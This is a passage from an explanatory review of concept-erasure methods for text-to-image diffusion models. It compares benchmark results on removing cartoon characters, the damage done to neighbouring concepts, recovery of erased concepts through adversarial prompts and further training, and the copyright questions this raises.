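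A method has an advantage if its retain set contains the same characters that the test uses. SPEED draws its retain set from a list based on Wikipedia page views. Li, Wang and colleagues don't print the list, but Pikachu and Hello Kitty are probably famous enough to be on it. If so, SPEED's low FID shows that it can protect characters on its list. The hero of a little-read webcomic would have too few page views to be included, so the result doesn't show whether SPEED would protect that character.

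In the team's celebrity experiment, the 100 people on the retain list were also the 100 people in the preservation test. SPEED's result of 86% after erasing 100 others is still impressive, because the test used full prompts and not just the protected names. But the test didn't measure how the model would draw a celebrity who was not on the retain list. This matters because, in the earlier matrix example, fully protecting one neighbour doubled the shift of another on the other side of the target.

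To check how much the preservation of neighbouring characters depends on the retain set (the characters a method is given to protect), a tester could split the neighbours at random, put one half in the retain set and test both halves. A larger gap between the two results would mean that preservation depends more on the retain set. The gap should be close to zero for methods that don't use one.

### Pikachu and the bananas

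Moon and colleagues looked more closely at what else disappears when a method erases Pikachu. They picked eight words from Pikachu's list of 100, four for cartoon or similar figures and four for things that share his colour or shape. The table shows in how many of ten pictures the detector found the thing named in the prompt.

| Word | Unedited | UCE | Concept Ablation | Safe Latent Diffusion | MACE | ESD | Selective Amnesia | Receler |
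|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | 8 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Lemon | 9 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Yellow bird | 10 | 7 | 10 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Bunny | 8 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Easter bunny | 8 | 6 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Stitch | 7 | 6 | 9 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Minion | 9 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Mickey | 9 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The unedited model drew bananas in eight of ten pictures. After ESD erased Pikachu, it drew them in two, and after Receler in one. After MACE, the model still drew a banana in the sample pictures, but in the wrong colour. A detector that only checks for bananas would miss this damage. Moon and colleagues conclude that MACE had unlearned the colour along with the character.

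Colour can't be the whole explanation, at least for ESD, which still drew yellow birds in eight of ten pictures but lost most of the bananas and lemons. It also lost more than half of the Easter bunnies, which need not be yellow. Moon and colleagues' more general explanation, that an edit affects whatever lies close to the target in CLIP's space, seems to fit better. The affected concepts can therefore be hard to guess, and a tester who chose neighbours by franchise or by looking at other cartoon animals would never have tried bananas.

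With ten pictures per word, a drop from eight to six could easily be chance, so UCE may not have harmed the model's ability to draw bananas. The team also selected these eight words as illustrations. Over Pikachu's full list of 100 words, the unedited model scored 76.5%, UCE 75.0%, ESD 57.2% and Receler 52.8%. ESD and Receler did cause damage, but bananas are among the worse cases.

### Good pictures in general, damage nearby

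HUB's results, averaged over its ten characters, are the clearest evidence against relying on a general quality score. In the table below, FID compares pictures made from 30,000 everyday captions with real photographs. ImageReward is a model that predicts how well people would think a picture fits its caption, and higher scores are better.

| Method | FID, everyday captions | ImageReward, everyday captions | Neighbours retained |
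|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 13.203 | 0.172 | 57.8% |
| Concept Ablation | 13.227 | 0.130 | 55.2% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 15.932 | 0.089 | 52.5% |
| UCE | 14.066 | 0.184 | 50.3% |
| MACE | 12.988 | −0.007 | 38.3% |
| ESD | 13.959 | −0.011 | 32.9% |
| Selective Amnesia | 26.307 | −0.028 | 19.9% |

ESD's FID rose by less than one point, from 13.203 to 13.959, but it lost more than 40% of the neighbours that the unedited model could draw. MACE's FID improved slightly, although it lost a third of the neighbours. Both methods also scored much lower on ImageReward. FID can miss these losses because it only measures how closely the pictures as a group resemble the photographs. A model that draws a convincing kitchen when the caption describes a bathroom can still have a good FID.

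I left Receler out of the table because two of its ten FID values, those for SpongeBob and Stitch, are almost identical to Selective Amnesia's and look like an error. The other eight average 13.9, which is close to ESD's score. Receler retained 37.1% of neighbouring characters.

UCE has the best combination of removal and retention in this benchmark, leaving the target in 3.4% of pictures generated from prompts that name it. But the results on descriptions suggest that UCE may mainly cut the link between a character and its name, and such a shallow edit would do less damage to neighbouring characters. A fair comparison would measure retention among edits that are equally good at removing the target when the prompt describes it without naming it.

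*Erasing More Than Intended* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) studied the same problem with objects and artists on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Its benchmark, EraseBench, sorts neighbours by how they relate to the target. The study tested similar-looking animals, such as tigers, after erasing "cat", and other fish of the same general kind, such as koi, after erasing "goldfish". It also tested pairs that people often mention together, such as the sun and the moon. The classifier was CLIP. Two of the figures for members of the same family come from *EraseBench* (2025), an earlier version of the study.

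| Method | Erased object still recognised | Similar-looking objects | Same family | Paired concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 86.5% | 85.0% | 92.1% | 88.5% |
| UCE | 41.8% | 82.7% | 87.5% | 86.1% |
| ESD | 24.5% | 65.9% | 65.1% | 70.6% |
| MACE | 15.6% | 66.4% | 66.9% | 70.7% |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7% | 64.3% | 60.1% | 64.6% |
| Receler | 8.1% | 65.4% | 36.7% | 57.5% |

The first column of figures comes from the test on similar-looking objects. UCE again preserved the most, but it also left the target recognisable far more often than the others. Receler and AdvUnlearn, which both train against prompts designed to bring the target back, removed the most and did the most damage to paired concepts and to members of the same family. Methods that removed more generally preserved less, although MACE removed more than ESD and also preserved slightly more in every column.

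The sun and the moon don't look much alike, so the damage to such paired concepts suggests that appearing together in training pictures is enough to put a neighbour at risk. Characters who always appear with the same friends would then be at risk too. The earlier version of the study illustrates a possible reason with maps showing which parts of a picture respond to which word. It gives only two examples: for a snake and a turtle, the map for one animal also covered the other, while the maps for a cat and an elephant stayed apart.

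### Whether the requested scene survives

Moon and colleagues also tested selective alignment, their term for whether an edited model still draws everything else in a prompt that names the target. For each of 1,000 prompts per character, a language model lists every physical thing the prompt mentions except the target. A vision-language model then answers whether each one is in the picture. For a prompt about Sonic wearing sunglasses on a rock above a lake with a fish in it, the questions cover the sunglasses, the rock, the lake and the fish. The score is the share of "yes" answers.

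The unedited model averaged only 56.6% over the ten characters. Concept Ablation scored 61.3%, MACE 59.4%, UCE 55.3%, ESD 54.8% and Receler 51.4%. So two models edited to leave out the character drew more of the other things than the original did. Moon and colleagues suggest that the character is one more thing to fit into the picture, and that the rest is easier to draw without it.

The change was largest for Pikachu. The unedited model drew 37.1% of the other things in his prompts, and the model edited with MACE drew 73.4%. Some of his prompts put him in clothes, such as a knight's armour. Perhaps the unedited model tends to draw the usual Pikachu and leave out the armour, while the edited model can more easily draw a substitute character wearing it. For Buzz Lightyear, the share fell with some methods, from 54.2% to 29.8% after ESD and 34.0% after UCE. If his prompts mention his helmet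 or wings, these may count as separate things and disappear with him. Part of the drop would then be an intended result of the edit, and a tester should remove such items from the questions.

MACE kept the requested scene better than the unedited model did, but it lost a third of the neighbouring concepts. Preserving the scene and preserving neighbours are therefore separate abilities, and a study that reported only one would leave out much of how the method performs.

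Counting objects doesn't check whether the fish is in the lake or on the rock, or whether a prompt for a watercolour still produces one. It can also score a picture too highly when the main subject is missing. In an example from EraseBench, the prompt asked for a tiger perched on a rocky outcrop, with mountains and a serene blue sky. After MACE had erased "cat", the picture had no tiger but still scored 50%, because three of the six questions were about the mountains and the sky.

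Other errors affect how the parts of a picture fit together. Saha and colleagues describe attribute leakage, in which a property meant for the erased object turns up on something else in the picture. *Erasure or Erosion?* (2026) examines how erasure affects composition in models edited to remove nudity. Its results may not carry over to characters, because removing nudity usually leaves the person in the scene, while removing Snoopy leaves a gap that the model has to fill.

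### Should the new picture match the old one?

Some researchers compare the edited model's picture with the one the unedited model makes from the same prompt and noise. In *Erase but Preserve*, Li, Fu and colleagues did this with LPIPS and with SSIM, which compares small patches at matching positions. Replacing the character from the first step, rather than after a delay, halved detection to 3.0% but cut SSIM from 0.467 to 0.319, and they consider the delay a worthwhile compromise.

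For prompts that name an erased character, Han and colleagues count a large LPIPS (a measure of perceptual difference) from the original picture as a success, while Li, Fu and colleagues treat resemblance to it as a success. A picture that keeps Snoopy's beach but replaces him with an ordinary dog would therefore score poorly in the first study and very well in the second. The second criterion is closer to what a user wants, but part of the picture is supposed to change, and that change reduces the resemblance.

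SSIM averages over the whole picture, so the effect is easy to estimate. If the character fills a fraction $f$ of the frame, then roughly

$$S \approx f\,s_{in} + (1-f)\,s_{out}$$

where $s_{in}$ is the average similarity inside the character's area and $s_{out}$ the average outside it. Suppose Snoopy fills 40% of the picture. An ideal edit leaves the background untouched ($s_{out}=1$) and replaces him completely (say $s_{in}=0.1$), which gives 0.64. A failed edit that leaves Snoopy exactly as he was and halves the similarity of the background gives 0.70. The failed edit scores higher, although it did the wrong thing in both areas. In a close-up where Snoopy fills 80% of the frame, the ideal edit would score only 0.28.

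Outlining the character in the original picture and comparing only what lies outside is a better check, because an edit no longer scores higher for leaving the character in place. It is still imperfect, since Snoopy's shadow should change with him and a smaller substitute exposes some beach that the original never showed. High similarity inside the outline would suggest that too much of Snoopy is left.

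Even outside the outline, similarity is a stricter standard than most users need. Someone who asks for a beach at sunset never sees the unedited model's picture, so they have no reason to care if the palm tree moves from left to right. The drop in SSIM shows that early replacement rearranged the scenes, but not that it lost anything the prompts asked for. Running HUB's questions on both versions would show whether the one with the lower detection rate left any of it out. If the beach, the sunset and the watercolour were all still there, I would choose the version with the 3.0% detection rate.

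Similarity to the original picture matters more when somebody already has that picture, such as an illustrator who saved the prompt and its noise and wants to make a small change to last month's work. It is also a useful check on prompts unrelated to the target, where an ideal edit to the model would leave the picture unchanged. For prompts that name the character, the tester should give priority to the questions about the requested scene.

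## Whether the character is gone from the model or only hard to reach

If a tester prompts an edited model for Snoopy thousands of times, by name and by description, and he never appears, that is good evidence that the model doesn't draw him in response to such prompts. It is much weaker evidence that no available input would make the model draw him, and weaker still that the weights no longer contain the information needed to do so.

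### How a suppressed character can survive

A variation on the earlier matrix example separates the three claims. Let "Snoopy" have the text vector $(1, 0)$, and let the unedited layer pass vectors through unchanged. Later layers turn $(1, 0)$ into a drawing of Snoopy. The anchor, "dog", overlaps with Snoopy and sits at $(0.6, 0.8)$. The smallest edit that sends "Snoopy" to "dog" gives the matrix

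$$W' = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The name "Snoopy" now produces an ordinary dog. But the edited layer maps the vector $(1.67, -1.33)$ to $(1, 0)$, the same output it gave for the name before the edit, so the later layers still draw Snoopy. There may be no word with that vector, so a test that uses only words might never find it.

If "dog" is at $(0, 1)$ instead, the edited layer maps every vector onto the dog's line, so no text input can produce $(1, 0)$ and Snoopy can't be reached through this layer. The later layers can still draw him, though, and a small change to one matrix would restore him.

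UCE's formula has the same structure. The edited matrix equals $W(I + B)$, where $B$ depends only on the text vectors and the chosen settings, so $B$ is the same in every cross-attention layer. If $I + B$ has an inverse, a single vector can undo the edit in all of those layers. The text encoder may not be able to produce exactly that vector, but its existence probably helps explain UCE's poor results against learned inputs.

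### What the audits can show

Researchers use several audits to check whether a model can still produce an erased character. In one, a program searches for prompts made of existing tokens, which often look like nonsense to a person. In another, a program learns a new input vector that need not match any word. Testers can also give the edited model part of a picture and see whether it fills in the character, or train the model further and see whether the character returns.

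A successful recovery doesn't always prove that the model retained the character. Some recoveries use learned inputs or training on pictures of the target, and people normally use such techniques to teach a model something new. In *Erased or Dormant?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) describe a "potential paradox", since the tools that personalise a model can also restore what an edit removed. They conclude that UCE and ESD only suppress concepts, because brief training brings the concepts back. That conclusion would be safer with a control, such as giving the same training to a model that had never seen the concept. If the edited model recovered the concept much faster than the control learned it, the edited model had probably retained something.

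Training on unrelated pictures largely avoids this problem. If the model can draw Snoopy again after training only on pictures of other subjects, it can't have learned what he looks like from those pictures.

### Optimised prompts

HUB also includes 1,000 optimised prompts for each of its ten characters. Ring-A-Bell generates them by adjusting a random prompt until its CLIP text embedding is close to that of the character's name. With these prompts, the detector found the character in 39.3% of pictures from unedited Stable Diffusion 1.5, 25.5% after Concept Ablation, 3.4% after ESD, 2.0% after UCE and 0.9% after Receler.

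The low scores are limited evidence of robustness because the optimised prompts are weak. On the unedited model, naming the character succeeded 68.3% of the time, much more often than the optimised prompts did. Concept Ablation was less effective against optimised prompts, which kept 65% of their success rate on the unedited model, than against named prompts, which kept 48%. Receler's 0.9% is below the detector's average false-alarm rate of 1.5%, so the pictures the detector flagged may not have contained the characters.

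Moon and colleagues suggest that this attack can check erasure "at the parameter level". This claim seems too strong, because the search uses only a text encoder, not the edited model. It looks for prompts close to the name, where most edits have their greatest effect, and cannot find the vector $(1.67, -1.33)$ in the example above.

### Mickey Mouse and SuMa

Nguyen and colleagues ran harder audits on three characters, Mickey Mouse, R2-D2 and Grumpy Cat. They used UnlearnDiff to optimise prompts against the edited model itself. They also learned one new input vector for each edited model and generated 200 pictures with it. The vision-language model LLaVA then judged whether each picture showed the character. The results below are for Mickey on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

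| Method | Found by name | Found with optimised prompt | Found with learned input | FID, everyday captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 96% | 94% | 97% | 17.0 |
| Concept Ablation | 0% | 89% | 96% | 18.7 |
| MACE | 0% | 93% | 95% | 17.0 |
| RACE | 0% | 7% | 97% | 24.4 |
| STEREO | 0% | 8% | 1% | 27.3 |
| SuMa | 0% | 19% | 19% | 22.5 |

All five edits appear to remove Mickey completely when the prompt names him. RACE, which trains against optimised prompts, also does well against those, but a learned input brings Mickey back as often as on the unedited model. Concept Ablation's 0% on prompts that name Mickey is hard to reconcile with HUB, where he often still appeared after that edit, so prompting by name was probably an easy test.

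Nguyen and colleagues, who developed SuMa, argue that a character corresponds to a whole region of text vectors and that erasing one vector leaves the others usable. To map the region, they erase the character, learn an input that brings it back, erase that input too, and repeat. In an experiment with STEREO, which works similarly, learned inputs still succeeded 85% of the time after it erased two such vectors, but only 3% after three.

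STEREO pushes the model away from these vectors. SuMa maps them onto a nearby region that stands for something more general, such as "robot" for R2-D2. It builds this region from vectors taken early in the learning process, before they settle on the particular character. If $u_j$ are the encoded vectors for the character and $P_V$ projects onto the replacement region, SuMa minimises

$$\sum_j \lVert W u_j - P_V W u_j \rVert^2$$

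in each cross-attention layer. The sum is zero when every vector for the character lands inside the replacement region. A second term keeps that region in place, and the training also includes Concept Ablation's loss.

SuMa is a large improvement over Concept Ablation, but the model can still produce Mickey. Someone with the learned vector would get him in about 19% of pictures, just under the 20% threshold below which Nguyen and colleagues count an attack as defeated. A different vector might work better than the one they found.

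SuMa's extra robustness came with a worse FID on everyday captions, which rose from 17.0 to 22.5 after erasing Mickey but only to about 18 after erasing a celebrity. Using a replacement region closer to the target lowered the average FID for the three characters from 22.3 to 17.7, but it raised the success rate of learned inputs from 17% to 83%.

SuMa's effect on neighbouring characters is unknown. Nguyen and colleagues designed it for targets that lie close to things the model should keep, but they report no results for Minnie Mouse or any other neighbour. HUB showed that an edit can badly damage neighbours while FID hardly changes, so a rise of more than five points is a reason to check Minnie before using SuMa on Mickey.

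Other studies of characters provide even less evidence of robustness. *Minimalist Concept Erasure in Generative Models* (2025) reports that a detector still found protected characters in 10% of pictures after erasure. However, it tested resistance to attacks on the erasure of nudity rather than characters, partly because some of the attacks come with prompts only for nudity.

### Characters that return after further training

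People who download an open model often train it further on a pet, a product or a house style. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) tested whether this extra training can accidentally bring back an erased character. They erased Iron Man from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with seven methods, trained each edited model on other characters, and then prompted it for Iron Man.

| Method | Iron Man found before further training | Iron Man found after |
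|---|---|---|
| EraseDiff | 0% | 37% |
| MACE | 10% | 27% |
| SHS | 0% | 13% |
| ESD | 0% | 10% |
| SDD | 0% | 10% |
| SalUn | 0% | 10% |
| UCE | 0% | 0% |

The rates are all close to multiples of one-thirtieth, which suggests about 30 pictures per method. If so, the difference between 10% and 13% is one picture, and UCE's true rate could still be nearly 10%. EraseDiff's 37% is much harder to explain by chance. The further training used other characters, so at least some of what EraseDiff had suppressed must have remained in the model.

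The same team's experiment with celebrities produced much larger effects. After the team erased 100 celebrities with ESD, a face detector recognised the targets in 14% of pictures, and training the model on other celebrities raised this to 95%. With UCE, the rate rose only from 0.1% to 0.4%. Erasing 100 people at once is a different task from erasing one character, so these figures don't predict how often Iron Man would return in a larger test.

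Further training can make an erased concept reappear even when the new pictures don't resemble it. *Erased but Recoverable* describes a test in which researchers erased "gun" from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and then trained the model on four pictures of a dog. When they had erased it with ESD, the detection rate for guns rose from 2% to up to 24%, depending on how they trained the model. With UCE, it rose from 8% to up to 14%.

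*Towards Irreversible Machine Unlearning for Diffusion Models* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) attributes the return of erased concepts to how the models are trained. Many erasure methods also train the model to keep its other abilities, which holds the edited weights close to the original ones, and the erasure loss doesn't bring the weights to a new stable point. Ordinary training can then pull the weights back towards their original values and restore the erased concept. The paper proposes training the model to memorise specific substitute images for the target's prompts, so that the weights settle at a new stable point.

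*Erased but Recoverable* proposes a different method, SHACE. Some attention heads, the parallel units within an attention layer, hardly change during ordinary training. SHACE leaves the 30 most stable heads alone and makes the edit elsewhere. In the dog test, guns returned in 6% of pictures with this protection and 34% without it. According to the paper, SHACE offers no general guarantee if somebody trains the model on the erased concept itself.

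Retraining can usually bring back an erased concept quickly. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) reports an experiment on versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 edited to remove Van Gogh's style. The researchers trained a small add-on for each version on pictures in that style. After 100 training steps, the style appeared in more than 80% of pictures from the models edited with ESD, SPM, UCE and ConceptPrune. With the researchers' own method, CeFlune, the share rose from 1% to 100%, which they suggest may be useful if someone later wants to reverse the erasure.

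AdvUnlearn did much better, with the style returning in only 27.5% of pictures. But it edits the text encoder, and the add-on changed only the image network, so this test may have left the edit untouched.

The amount of training needed to bring back an erased concept also depends on which weights the edit changed. According to *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026), golf balls erased with ESD-u returned after training on just 50 pictures, while ESD-x was about four times as resistant. The paper's explanation is that ordinary training updates the same weights that ESD-u changes. Receler was the most resistant method the paper compared.

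### Redirected or destroyed

These results raise the question of whether any edit destroys a model's knowledge of a concept or edits only steer the model away from it. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) tested this by running several audits on the same edited models. They erased ten kinds of object and three artists' styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4, but no characters. In one audit, the unedited model ran the first 10 of 50 denoising steps and the edited model ran the rest. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased concept and, in the last column, unrelated concepts.

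| Method | Target, by name | Target, learned input | Target, half-finished picture | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 62.1% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 54.8% | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 36.9% | 70.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 21.2% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 52.2% |

UCE and ESD-x fit the idea of redirection well, because the name no longer produces the target but a different input or a head start on the image does. Redirection would also explain why UCE resisted further training in the Iron Man test yet does worst here against learned inputs. These results fit the earlier signs that UCE mainly cuts the link between the name and the character, and they suggest that the cut is durable.

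Gradient ascent, which Kumari and colleagues tried and dropped, trains the model to do badly on pictures of the target. In this comparison, it comes closest to destroying the target. Lu and colleagues also found that the model tended to produce the same replacement as the edit grew stronger, whereas ESD's replacements varied. They expected this pattern if generation is still steered toward the target but the model can no longer draw it. Even so, adding extra noise during generation recovered a church in a case where optimised prompts and learned inputs had both failed.

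The last column makes the evidence for destruction harder to interpret. After gradient ascent, the classifier recognised unrelated concepts only 52% of the time, compared with 75% after UCE. A model that has become worse at generating images in general will also be worse at generating the target, even if it still encodes the target.

STEREO's 21% also calls for some caution, because the layout settles early and a picture that is a fifth finished may already show the target's outline. The much lower rate for gradient ascent suggests that what the edited model retains of the target still affects the rate, but this audit doesn't measure that alone.

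Polowczyk, Polowczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Self-Regeneration*, draw a similar distinction between short-term forgetting, which a little training reverses, and long-term forgetting, which takes longer to undo. They retrained edited versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 on a few pictures of nudity. The nudity detection rate rose from 20% to 68% for ESD, from 9% to 25% for MACE and from 0% to 7% for EraseDiff. EraseDiff looks the most thorough, but before retraining its FID was 233, against 17 for the unedited model, and it drew a clothed person whatever the prompt. MACE's FID was only 18, so it is better evidence that an edit can slow recovery without wrecking the model.

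All of these audits infer what the weights contain from the pictures the model generates. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) examines the weights themselves. It reports that supposedly erased knowledge was still detectable there, that it resurfaced after training on other data, and that the network tended to return to its original way of encoding that knowledge. This supports Yuan and colleagues' explanation. None of the character studies above examines an image generator's weights this way, though doing so would give the most direct evidence of whether an edit had removed a character.

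### Hosted services and released weights

How much evidence a developer needs depends on what users can do with the model. The operator of a hosted service controls the prompt, the weights, the sampling process and the filters on finished pictures. Users normally can't supply their own vectors or retrain the model, so learned inputs mostly don't affect what they can generate. The method by Li and colleagues, which swaps the character's text vectors during generation, could work well here even though it removes none of the model's knowledge of the character.

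However, if a hosted service lets users upload a picture and repaint part of it, they can provide the kind of visual context that Lu and colleagues used in their audits. If it also offers custom training, the Iron Man results become relevant. The operator should therefore test every kind of input the service accepts, and repeat the tests when it adds a new one.

When a model's weights are released, users can remove any safeguard that runs during generation. Yuan and colleagues note this about filters, and it is also true of an erasing adapter supplied as a separate file. Merging the edit into the weights prevents this, but the developer still can't stop users from trying to recover the character by learning new inputs or training the model further.

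A fair standard for removing Snoopy from a released model would be that ordinary training on other subjects doesn't bring him back, and that deliberately restoring him takes about as much effort as teaching him to a model trained without him. No published character test makes that comparison of effort. Requiring that nobody can ever teach the model to draw him would be unreasonable, since people can teach new characters to models that have never seen them. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, the question has less practical importance because many people already have the unedited weights.

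### Whether suppression is enough for copyright

One argument for accepting suppression is that viewers encounter a character only in pictures. A service that never delivers a picture of Snoopy doesn't compete with licensed pictures of him. The Guangzhou court's order on Ultraman likewise concerned the pictures users could generate in normal use. Removing every trace of Snoopy from the weights might also make the model worse at drawing ordinary white dogs with black ears, which aren't under copyright.

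The English High Court's ruling in *Getty Images v Stability AI* (November 2025) supports this view. The court held that Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy" under UK law because its weights did not store or reproduce the photographs used in training. On that reasoning, a model that has learned what Snoopy looks like isn't a copy of a *Peanuts* strip, so there may be nothing in the weights for the developer to delete.

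Copyright also covers making and distributing copies that nobody looks at, such as unlicensed Snoopy prints that a company makes and keeps in a locked cupboard. A week after the Getty ruling, a Munich court held in *GEMA v OpenAI* that song lyrics memorised by a language model were copies within the model, even though they existed only as numerical parameters. If a court applied the same reasoning to an image generator, an edit that only blocked the character's name might leave an infringing copy in the weights, and anyone distributing the weights would distribute that copy too.

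US law could support either position. The Copyright Act defines a copy as an object from which a work can be perceived or reproduced, including "with the aid of a machine or device". In a May 2025 report on AI training, the US Copyright Office said that weights may count as copies if they retain substantial protected expression. In August 2024, a federal judge in California let artists pursue a claim that Stable Diffusion itself contains copies of their work, but he decided only that the claim was plausible.

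This debate applies less clearly to characters. The Munich case concerned specific lyrics that a model would reproduce almost word for word from simple prompts. A model's ability to draw Snoopy in new scenes is more general, and less like a stored strip. But if Sag is right, the features the model has learned are largely the ones the character's copyright protects. A court could therefore find that the weights contain protected expression without finding any particular drawing in them.

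A hosted service that reliably suppresses a character probably removes most of the future legal risk from its images. Suppression doesn't undo any copying during training, which the studios are also suing Midjourney over. A developer that releases weights has more reason to care what remains in them, at least in a country that follows the Munich approach.

In such a dispute, the owner would need to show that the edited model still contained the character. If the owner recovered the character through learned inputs, the developer could argue that the model had learned to draw the character from the owner's own pictures. That argument would be much weaker if the character returned after training on four pictures of a dog.
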